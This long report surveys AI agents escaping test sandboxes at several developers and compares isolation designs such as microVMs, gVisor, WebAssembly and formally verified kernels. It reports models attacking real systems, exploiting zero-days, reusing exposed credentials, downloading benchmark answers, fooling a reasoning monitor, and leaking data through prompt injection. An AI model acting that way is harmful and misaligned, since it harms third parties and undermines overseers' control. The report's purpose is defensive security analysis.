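Anthropic has not said how many of the runs had an open connection, so the rate of 1 in 23,500 is not the chance that Claude will use one. If only a few hundred did, six would be a substantial share. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Most of those transcripts did not come from tests of this kind, so dividing seven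 by 481 million would be even less informative.

### One contractor and three AI companies

The same testing company was involved in incidents at two other developers. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise. The incident closely resembled the one involving Opus 4.7. The model had been told it was offline, a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain.

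Meta confirmed its own incident the next day. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the victim's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear whether the model had also obtained internal data.

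All three companies relied on the same supplier, so these incidents show that one supplier's mistake can affect several companies. They are not independent evidence of how often AI companies misconfigure their sandboxes.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached the internet from its sandbox during an unrelated test, in which the security startup Frontier Security was checking how well the model could defend systems. The Next Web (2026) reports that Frontier had left the sandbox's outgoing internet access open by mistake. Kimi K3 probed its environment, downloaded the benchmark's answers from GitHub and read the solution. It did not break into anyone's systems. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a dispute over whether to blame the model's behavior or the test's configuration.

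Kimi K3 found this route even though it is not one of the strongest models. In NIST's test of a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Frontier concluded that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it" (quoted in Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*).

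AISI's problem was different because it had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. It intended them to attack only a simulated network. The instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not cover what the agents could do on the wider internet. AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. No technical barrier had failed, because the limit existed only in the designers' intentions and, in part, in the instructions.

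| Incident | How agents got beyond the test | Software flaw needed to get out | Who first noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Docker's control interface was open by mistake | None | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 8 to 13 | A shared package service had its own internet connection | Previously unknown | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | The kernel was out of date, and a stolen key was still readable | Publicly known | OpenAI |
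| Claude, four incidents | The internet connection was open by mistake | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | The internet connection was open by mistake | None | Irregular |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | The internet connection was open by mistake | None | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | The internet connection was open by mistake | None | Frontier Security |
| AISI's tests | AISI had allowed internet access | None | AISI |

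### Ordinary mistakes or greater capability

Horatau, a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that OpenAI's case was a failure of security operations and not a demonstration of what AI can do. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Security engineers have known about this mistake for decades, and they design modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get through. Horatau thinks OpenAI should have designed for hostile code from the start.

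Much of the evidence supports this view. In the incidents at Irregular and Frontier, a correct network setting would have kept the agents offline, however skilled they were. OpenAI's case involved a shared credential, an out-of-date kernel and two alerts that people could have handled differently. Even the agent with root access on its virtual machine could not get past the outbound network controls directly, and it might have remained contained without Artifactory.

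The argument is weaker for the days after July 6. By then OpenAI had removed the shared credential and closed the holes it knew about. Those fixes might have stopped an attacker who could use only published flaws, as OpenAI presumably expected, but the agents found a new flaw within two days. Over the whole episode they discovered at least three zero-days in one commercial product. Horatau could rightly reply that a good design would not have depended on Artifactory being free of flaws, but many organizations have similar shared services, and until recently few had to worry that a program installing packages would find zero-days in the package server.

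OpenAI's assessment falls between the two positions. OpenAI considers the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorization, but also writes that the basic rules of security, such as least privilege, separation and strong authentication, still apply to such groups. Because the agents were skilled and numerous, defenders had less time, and a smaller mistake was enough to let the agents escape.

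To help separate the two causes, researchers could put older and newer models in copies of the same flawed environment, simulate everything outside it, and see which models get out and how. The published incidents don't provide such a comparison. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents on OpenAI's message board, but this may partly reflect how many copies of it OpenAI ran and what those copies had learned from the earlier leak.

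A model's conduct also affects the outcome, independently of its skill. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. It later revised this view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned selectively in favor of continuing and had acted recklessly.

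The internal research model had stopped by itself, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better conduct would make a configuration error less dangerous, but an operator could hardly rely on it while the rate is still roughly 30%.

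Anthropic's findings also raise a doubt about monitoring models' reasoning, which is part of OpenAI's new defenses. One of Anthropic's reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated and the monitor, like the model, treated it as simulated. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the incident.

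### What the incident reports leave out

OpenAI set the period covered by Wijk and colleagues' study, June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the message board's origins in May and the attack of July 19. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six of them closely matched questions that METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The study also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or what repairs OpenAI made. As a result, no one has published an independent account of why the layers of safeguards failed, which matters most for sandbox design.

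The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and they could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected, then added a much broader set, for a total of around 1,300. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their editorial decisions.

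Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, often millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they suspect that it described the agents too charitably. They could not rule out that it misled them deliberately. Their counts of participating agents are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, because the investigators could trace messages back to the runs that sent them.

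Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader in some respects. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, but Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but initially withheld the others to protect the organizations that Claude attacked.

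Much less is public about Meta's case. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask what the misconfiguration was, which isolation standards applied to the test and when the company first detected the activity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all publicly blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular without identifying the faulty setting, so other operators cannot check whether they have made the same mistake. OpenAI has said that Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain such tests.

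## Smaller isolation layers: microVMs, user-space kernels and WebAssembly

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved its research workloads into microVMs. MicroVMs, gVisor and WebAssembly all narrow the interface between an agent's code and the host. This brings them closer to meeting Anderson's condition that people should be able to analyze the checking mechanism, but each design still depends on other, larger software.

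### Firecracker

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that cloud companies running different customers' code on one server traditionally had to choose between virtual machines, which were more secure, and containers, which had less overhead. AWS built Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, to combine strong security with low overhead. AWS uses it to run Lambda, its service for executing short pieces of customers' code on demand.

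When an agent's program opens a file inside a Firecracker microVM, the system call goes to a guest kernel that serves only that microVM. The guest kernel works out which disk blocks it needs and leaves a request in memory that it shares with Firecracker. Firecracker reads those blocks from a single large file on the host. The host never has to interpret a file name or directory from the guest, so the guest can't mislead it with a planted link, the way attackers misled runc. Network packets take a similar route. KVM, in the host's kernel, runs the guest's code on the processor and keeps its memory separate.

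Firecracker leaves out USB, displays, sound and other devices that server programs don't need. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives its size as 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. By May 2026 it had about 85,000 lines, according to *AI Code Sandboxes*, although part of the difference may come from how the lines were counted. Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors unless a programmer turns the checks off for part of the code.

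Firecracker itself runs in a sandbox. A companion program called the jailer sets up namespaces and control groups, gives up its root privileges and starts a separate Firecracker process for each microVM. A filter then limits that process to a few dozen system calls. An attacker who breaks out of the guest and takes over Firecracker would still have to escape this second sandbox.

KVM has no such confinement, because it is part of the host's kernel. The trusted computing base of a Firecracker sandbox therefore includes a Linux kernel hundreds of times larger than Firecracker. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, a flaw in KVM that let a guest gain root access to the host.

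For virtual machines, Firecracker microVMs start quickly and use little memory. Colyer's *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the paper by Agache and colleagues, gives a start-up time of about 100 to 150 milliseconds and a memory overhead of about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. One server can start up to 150 microVMs per second. Disk access was slow because Firecracker handled requests one after another.

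### gVisor

Google developed gVisor, a user-space kernel. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor passes it to the Sentry, an ordinary program that performs most of a kernel's functions. The Sentry has its own memory management, file system and network code, and it can often handle the call without involving the host. If it needs a file from the host, it gets it through a separate process, the Gofer, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still can't open host files directly.

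In 2019 gVisor's Sentry supported 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls, but its own filter let it make only 53 different calls to the host. To support so many calls, the Sentry has to reproduce much of what Linux does, so gVisor is not a small program even though its interface to the host is small. Its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents most memory errors.

gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains the benefit with a flaw in Linux's networking code. The attack used the loopback interface, through which programs on one machine talk to each other. In gVisor this traffic stays inside the Sentry, so the attack never reaches the faulty code in the host. Even if the Sentry had the same flaw, the attacker would control only the Sentry and would need a second flaw to go further.

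The extra layer slows down some kinds of work. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) found almost no difference in pure computing. But on a 10-gigabit network link, one gVisor container reached only 0.8 gigabits per second, while Firecracker was about as fast as ordinary Linux. A message and its reply took 319 microseconds with gVisor, 371 with Firecracker and 149 with a normal container. gVisor was also slow for programs that request memory in many small pieces.

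Operators can speed up gVisor's networking by letting it use the host's network code. This raised the speed to about 3 gigabits per second but also increased the number of permitted host calls from 53 to 68. The newer version that *AI Code Sandboxes* tested in 2026 permitted 84.

### WebAssembly and unikernels

WebAssembly is a portable format for programs. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates a WebAssembly program into processor instructions. The format has no instruction for making a system call, and the translated code should be able to read and write only a block of memory that the runtime sets aside for it. To affect anything else, the program has to call imports, which are functions that the surrounding software supplies. If no import opens a network connection, the program can't open one.

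WebAssembly can make the interface between sandboxed code and the host as narrow as an operator likes. The trusted code includes the runtime, the compiler that translates the module into machine code, and every imported function. A compiler bug can be enough to allow an escape, because the translated code usually runs in the same process as the runtime. An imported function that runs any command on the host would also defeat the sandbox, even if the runtime had no flaws.

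WebAssembly's main drawback for an agent is its limited compatibility with existing software. A coding agent uses compilers, package managers and databases written for Linux, and someone would have to rebuild each one for WebAssembly. According to Colyer, AWS ruled out isolation by a language runtime for a similar reason. WebAssembly is probably better suited to running a single tool or a short generated script than a whole development environment.

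A unikernel combines one application with only the operating-system functions it needs and runs the result as a virtual machine. This reduces the code inside the guest, but the host still relies on a hypervisor and a virtual machine monitor. AWS ruled out unikernels too. Most unikernels can run only one program, so they are a poor fit for agents that constantly install and start others.

### How much of the host kernel remains in use

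System-call counts can exaggerate the benefit of these designs, because one call may trigger a lot of kernel code. Anjali and colleagues therefore counted the lines of host-kernel code that ran during ten-minute tests of computing, networking, memory allocation and file writing.

| Setup | Host system calls permitted | Kernel lines executed | Share of the kernel's 806,318 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
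| Ordinary Linux processes | About 350 | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Linux containers | About 306 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Firecracker permitted about one-eighth as many system calls as containers but used only 15% fewer lines of kernel code. gVisor used slightly more kernel code than containers. One reason is that Firecracker and gVisor both ran on KVM in these tests, which added kernel code that containers don't need. gVisor also relied on the host for memory, files and network access, and its requests ran much of the same code as a container's.

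gVisor made far fewer requests, though. In the memory test, it called one kernel function 5,382 times, while containers called it more than a million times. The difference matters less for security than for speed, because an attacker may need to reach a faulty line of code only once.

gVisor may still be safer than a container, because the study ran only ordinary programs, which never touched most of the system calls available to them. An attacker in a container can search those unused calls for a flaw, while gVisor's filter blocks most of them. Anjali and colleagues describe their results as only a hint about security. But the results count against the idea that a narrow interface removes most of the host kernel from the trusted computing base.

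*AI Code Sandboxes* compared newer versions inside five sandbox products. Each product loaded the same Python data-analysis libraries 100 times while the researchers recorded which system calls reached the host.

| Isolation software | Type | Different host calls observed | Calls its filter allows | CVEs from May 2024 to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | Not measured | 2 |
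| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 2 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 3 |
| runc, as used by Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 4 |

This order is what we would expect from the designs. The container had no filter because Daytona chose to start its containers in a privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual filter.

The way a company packages the software can also undo some of the benefit. Arrakis, the product that uses Cloud Hypervisor, let ordinary programs inside the guest use KVM to start virtual machines. The Januscape attack, which became public less than two months later, requires this feature.

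### Flaws in the small layers

Until 2026, Firecracker had no published escape from the guest to the host. In January of that year, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let it follow a link and overwrite files on the host. Fan and colleagues found the same kind of error throughout container software. The jailer is meant to stop an attacker who has already left the microVM, but in this case the second barrier also gave attackers another component to attack.

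The more serious flaw followed in April. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a program with root privileges in the guest could change a simulated device's settings after the device had started, which could make Firecracker write outside the intended area of memory. The program could then crash Firecracker and perhaps run code on the host, though running code would require further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw, which Anthropic reported, did not affect any AWS service.

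The faulty code was in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices to a computer. Amazon Science had named the lack of a PCI bus as one way Firecracker was simpler than QEMU. The developers later added PCI as an option, and AWS warns that turning it off may slow disk and network traffic. Users who wanted more speed had to accept some of the complexity that the original design avoided.

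Cloud Hypervisor, also written in Rust, had its first published escape flaw in May 2026. The flaw, a memory error in the simulated disk, affected the default settings. Edera, which sells a competing product, points out in *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* that simulating devices involves handling shared memory directly, where Rust's protections are weakest.

gVisor's record is better on escapes. *AI Code Sandboxes* found three gVisor CVEs in the two years to May 20, 2026. None was from 2026, and none let an attacker take over the host. Two leaked information about the host, and the third let unprivileged users open restricted files because a gVisor process started out with permissions like root's, as releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* records. The only published gVisor escape dates from 2018. But gVisor also silently ignores any AppArmor profile that an operator assigns to it, so an operator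 could believe that a second barrier was in place when it wasn't.

Wasmtime had the largest cluster of flaws. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. The developers had found 11 of them with AI tools in a three-week search. Two were critical and allowed an escape from the sandbox:

- CVE-2026-34987 let a program reach the host's memory, but only with a compiler called Winch, which OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) notes is not the default.
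- CVE-2026-34971 was in the default compiler, Cranelift, but only on ARM processors. Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language project, adds that Wasmtime's default protections against processor flaws also blocked it.

Neither flaw affected Cranelift on Intel and AMD processors, which was the most common setup and had received the most scrutiny. Developers had mathematically verified the relevant part of Cranelift, but the model they used was out of date.

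### What a low count proves

libkrun had the fewest CVEs of the five programs in the table, and *AI Code Sandboxes* refuses to rank it for that reason. Zero published flaws could mean that the software has none, that nobody has looked, or that developers fixed flaws without announcing them. libkrun has no public program of automated testing and no academic studies, so a lack of searching is the most likely explanation. gVisor's low count is more informative because its developers test it continuously with automatically generated inputs.

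Wasmtime had a good record in 2025, with few advisories, and its developers already used a memory-safe language, automated testing and code audits. It still contained flaws that had been there for a long time. Although the advisory count was higher in April, users who installed the updates had a safer runtime than before.

Edera is more pessimistic. It argues that AI can fully explore a 50,000-line program in hours, so AI will find its flaws faster than developers can fix them. Edera thinks the only lasting solution is to remove the virtual machine monitor, as its own product does by using the Xen hypervisor. Edera gave this product the only A in its comparison. Xen has had serious flaws too, as Edera admits, and a program on the host still has to read messages from the guests.

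Developers can use the same search tools, and they may be able to finish searching a small program. In Wasmtime's case, discoveries slowed after the first week and stopped after the second. This is modest evidence that one set of tools had found most of what it could, although a stronger model might find more. A search of the whole Linux kernel is much further from running out of discoveries.

Fixes also have to reach the products that contain the software. In the cases *AI Code Sandboxes* examined, the developers of the isolation software released a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw. But Arrakis was still using a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted more than 15 months earlier, in February 2025. The self-hosted version of E2B, another sandbox product, used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default. CVE-2026-5747 affects that version, but only if PCI is on.

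### How Anthropic contains its products

Companies rarely explain their sandboxes in much detail. Willison (2026), who often complains about this, praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. It describes three products with different kinds of isolation.

On claude.ai, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for one session, and the agent has no access to the user's computer. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from returning to a half-finished project in the same workspace or editing the user's own files.

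Claude Code can run on a developer's computer, where it needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts, but users approved about 93% of them and became less attentive as the number grew. The company then added operating system sandboxes, Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files and write within its project folder, but by default it can't use the network. The sandboxes reduced permission prompts by 84%. Unlike a full virtual machine, such a sandbox doesn't have to start a second operating system, but the agent shares the computer's kernel.

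The network block is especially important because the agent can read so much. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so safeguards that look for instructions against the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A network block or a rule against reading the credentials file would have stopped the leak.

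Claude Cowork is for office workers, who are less likely to understand the commands they would have to approve. Its first version ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine with its own kernel. Credentials stayed on the host. For each session, the virtual machine received a separate token with limited rights, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's login.

This was not enough to keep the user's data inside. An attacker could place a file in the shared folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude would then read other files in the folder and upload them to that account through Anthropic's public interface. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without that interface. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the permitted service also stored files for anyone with a key.

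Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Running there probably makes it weaker than a filter on the host. Armadin, for example, switched off Cowork's network filter after becoming root in the virtual machine.

Anthropic concludes that standard components such as gVisor and hypervisors held, while its own additions failed. Its incidents support this, but the attack Accomplish AI discovered in July complicates it. The weak point was the guest's Linux kernel, a well-tested standard component. Anthropic's design relied on the kernel to guard the connection to the Mac's files, which it couldn't do reliably.

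### What a useful agent needs

The main objection to small isolation layers is that an agent sealed inside one can't do much. It needs packages, a network connection and credentials, and each adds more software. Firecracker may have 85,000 lines of code, but the package server, proxy and cloud services around it can have millions. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through such a package server.

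A demonstration by two gVisor developers shows how quickly these additions accumulate. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes. To make this work, they gave the sandboxes access to the graphics driver and let them send raw network packets and share communication channels with the host. One agent could not display a screenshot in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site without being told to. The screenshot showed only gVisor's website, but it could have shown something confidential. gVisor was not at fault, because the agent had permission to use the web.

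Operators have four main ways to keep these additions small, and each makes the agent less useful in some way.

A narrow broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds a credential and performs only a few specific operations. An agent could ask it for a customer's order history, for example, but couldn't send arbitrary commands to the database. Developers have to anticipate and program each operation, so the agent can't handle an unusual request that a direct connection would have allowed. The broker is also new custom software, which Anthropic found to be the least reliable kind.

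Under default-deny egress, the agent can reach only approved destinations, so it may be unable to look up an error message or fetch an unexpected package. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as allowing everything an agent can do there, which means checking what a service offers as well as who runs it. The filter itself can also fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes blocked one type of network traffic when it created a network but did not reapply the rule when Docker restarted.

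Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't stop an agent from misusing them right away, and deleting a database takes only seconds. They can also expire during an overnight task and interrupt it, unless a program renews them automatically. That program needs a longer-lived credential and becomes another target.

Disposable environments remove anything that an attacker or an agent has left behind, including altered programs and hidden instructions, but the agent must reinstall its tools each time and loses its unfinished work. But companies are increasingly giving agents memories, scheduled tasks and permanent workspaces. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions in any of these would load again whenever the agent starts. An operator who discards the microVM after every session can therefore still bring the attack back by restoring the saved files.

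Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to supervise and repair. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs that they could retrieve only afterwards. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent inside couldn't help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and onto the host, leaving only code execution inside. It also moved out local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, partly because some of them have to work with databases and other programs on the host. These servers now run without the virtual machine's isolation, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

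## Formally verified isolation and what its proofs cover

Firecracker and gVisor leave an agent less code to attack, but their developers still rely mainly on testing and review to find the remaining errors. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification, can provide stronger evidence. The proof covers every possible input, including any that a more skilled agent might find later, rather than only those somebody thought to test. However, the specification itself may be wrong or incomplete, and the proof depends on assumptions about everything outside it.

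### How researchers proved seL4 correct

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the processor, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. File systems, network software and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code behaves exactly as specified. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

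They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines the effect of each system call without explaining how the kernel achieves it. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the kernel that actually runs. They then proved that each level does only what the level above it allows:

*behaviors of the C code ⊆ behaviors of the executable specification ⊆ behaviors of the abstract specification*

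The researchers proved each of these steps by matching the states of the two levels. Suppose the C kernel is in a state *s* and the specification is in a matching state *σ*. If an operation takes the C kernel from *s* to *s′*, the researchers had to show that the specification allows the same operation to go from *σ* to some *σ′* that matches *s′*. Showing this for every operation proved that no sequence of system calls could make the C kernel do something the specification forbids.

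Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every system call. The researchers proved more than 150 of them, including that a reference to a thread's record always points to a real thread record. Their model lets user programs do anything, so the result does not depend on an agent's goals or intelligence.

seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives instructions directly to the processor. The proof had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine for general tools and 11 for seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. Students and other early users had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, a later overview by one of the kernel's creators, puts the proofs at well over a million lines.

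### From correct code to isolated programs

A kernel can follow its specification and still let one program overwrite another's memory, if the specification allows it. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues therefore proved security properties of the specification. The C code follows the specification, so it has these properties too. They also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted on platforms where that proof exists.

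seL4 controls access with capabilities in Hardy's sense. The integrity theorem shows that a program can change only the data that its capabilities permit it to change. Confidentiality is harder to define. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two states of the whole machine look identical to a program A, even though secrets elsewhere may differ. Roughly, the theorem is that

*if s ≈ t, then next(s) ≈ next(t)*

unless the policy allows information to flow to A. If this is true at every step, A can never learn anything about the secrets.

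According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the integrity theorem requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and the confidentiality theorem applies only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. If an operator grants the wrong capabilities, even a flawless kernel won't isolate the components. On some platforms, a verified start-up program can set up the system from a written description, so people need to check only the description.

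The proofs also differ between processors. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the company Proofcraft has completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm by finishing the confidentiality proof. The proofs now include virtual processors, according to the seL4 Summit (2026). This matters for agents because seL4 has no file system or network software of its own, so an agent that needs Linux tools would run in a Linux virtual machine on top of it. But Heiser notes that the verification applies only when the kernel uses a single processor core, a severe restriction on a modern server.

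### Flaws at the edge of the proof

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust: about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, 1,200 lines of boot code, the handling of processor caches, and the hardware itself. They must also assume that no device writes to memory where it shouldn't. Many network cards and graphics processors can write to memory directly, and the usual defense is a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that restricts where they can write. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified setups covers the IOMMU.

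The Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but it has found defects in every class of unverified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, fixed three security flaws that fit this pattern:

- On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with enough authority could crash the kernel through an operation on the processor's cache. Verified configurations had this flaw because the proof assumes that such operations are safe.
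- On some Arm systems, the kernel did not properly save and restore one processor register when switching between programs. Verified configurations had this flaw too, because the proof assumes that switching works.
- On Intel-type processors, a malicious virtual machine monitor and its guest could together run code inside the kernel. No proof covered this configuration.

The assumptions therefore mattered in practice. But they also gave the developers a shorter list of things to check than the developers of an unverified kernel have, and the July release focused on checking them.

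### Verified hypervisors

Most agents that run in virtual machines depend on a hypervisor much larger than seL4. In 2021 Li and colleagues at Columbia University showed how to verify part of KVM, which Firecracker and QEMU use on Linux. Their version, SeKVM, moves the code that controls access to memory into a core of about 3,800 lines and treats the rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel as untrusted. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even if an attacker takes over everything else on the host. The proof covers several processor cores working at once, but not timing channels or faulty hardware. A virtual machine still has to encrypt its own network and disk traffic.

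SeKVM would only partly contain an agent. A flaw like Januscape could still give the agent control of the untrusted host kernel. The agent could not then read other virtual machines' memory, but it could use the host's network connection.

AWS runs the first hypervisor with such a proof in a major public cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that controls the tables determining which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of AWS's hypervisor must request access through it. InfoQ (2026) dates the commercial release to June 2026, and Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine runs on all instances with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

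*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that AWS's proofs about the engine ran to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and a 2026 conference talk by Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000. They cover confidentiality, integrity, correct behavior and the absence of memory errors. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but later descriptions limit the proofs to creating, running and removing virtual machines, along with some error handling. The proofs do not yet cover virtual interrupts or PCI device management, and Firecracker's most serious flaw of 2026 was in its own PCI support. AWS also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. It plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

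The engine separates one AWS virtual machine from another. Two agents in containers inside the same virtual machine share an unverified Linux kernel, so a customer who wants the verified boundary between them has to run each agent in its own virtual machine.

### Proofs for WebAssembly

A WebAssembly sandbox depends on its compiler to insert the right memory checks. Johnson and colleagues (2021) avoided trusting the compiler by building VeriWasm, which inspects the compiled machine code and rejects any program that might reach outside its own memory. They proved that the inspection method is sound. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) instead built vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox.

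Neither tool controls what a program does through its imports. WaVe, a runtime from 2023, addresses this gap with a proof that its file and network functions stay within the sandbox's limits. None of these proofs applies to Wasmtime, the runtime with 12 advisories in April 2026.

| System | Proved | Trusted or not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | C code, compiled code on some platforms, integrity and confidentiality | Boot code, some assembly code, hardware, devices that write to memory, timing |
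| SeKVM | The core's protection of virtual machines' data | Hardware and timing; the proof does not protect the host's own Linux system |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Main operations on virtual machines, integrity and confidentiality | Rust compiler, hardware, PCI devices and virtual interrupts |
| VeriWasm | The method for checking compiled programs | The checker's own code, the runtime and its imports |
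| vWasm | The compiler's sandboxing | The runtime and its imports |
| WaVe | File and network functions | The host's kernel and the hardware |

### A proved kernel with an unproved package proxy

Suppose an operator runs two agents, A and B, on a verified configuration of seL4. Both need packages, so the operator adds an unverified proxy that fetches them from the internet through a network driver. A separate program, the vault, stores passwords. Each agent has a channel to the proxy, the proxy has a channel to the driver, and none of these four programs has a capability for the vault. Agent A then takes control of the proxy by sending it a malformed request that exploits a bug.

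| Guarantee | Still true? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kernel follows its specification | Yes | The proof allows ordinary programs, including the proxy, to do anything |
| A cannot read or change the vault's data | Yes, apart from timing channels | Neither A nor the proxy has a capability for the vault |
| A cannot write directly to B's memory | Yes | A has no capability for it |
| A cannot influence B | No | The proxy can send B an altered package, which B will run |
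| A's data stays off the internet | No | The operator had to let data flow from A to the proxy and from the proxy to the network |

In the last two rows, the policy already allowed the flows, and nobody had proved that the proxy would use them properly, so no theorem failed. Even if OpenAI had run its containers on a perfect kernel, agents could still have reached the internet and left each other messages through its package service.

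If A also takes over the network driver, and the network card can write anywhere in memory, A could make the card overwrite the kernel. Every row would then fail, because the proof assumes that devices don't do this. The Foundation therefore requires drivers for devices with such memory access to be verified for the proof to apply.

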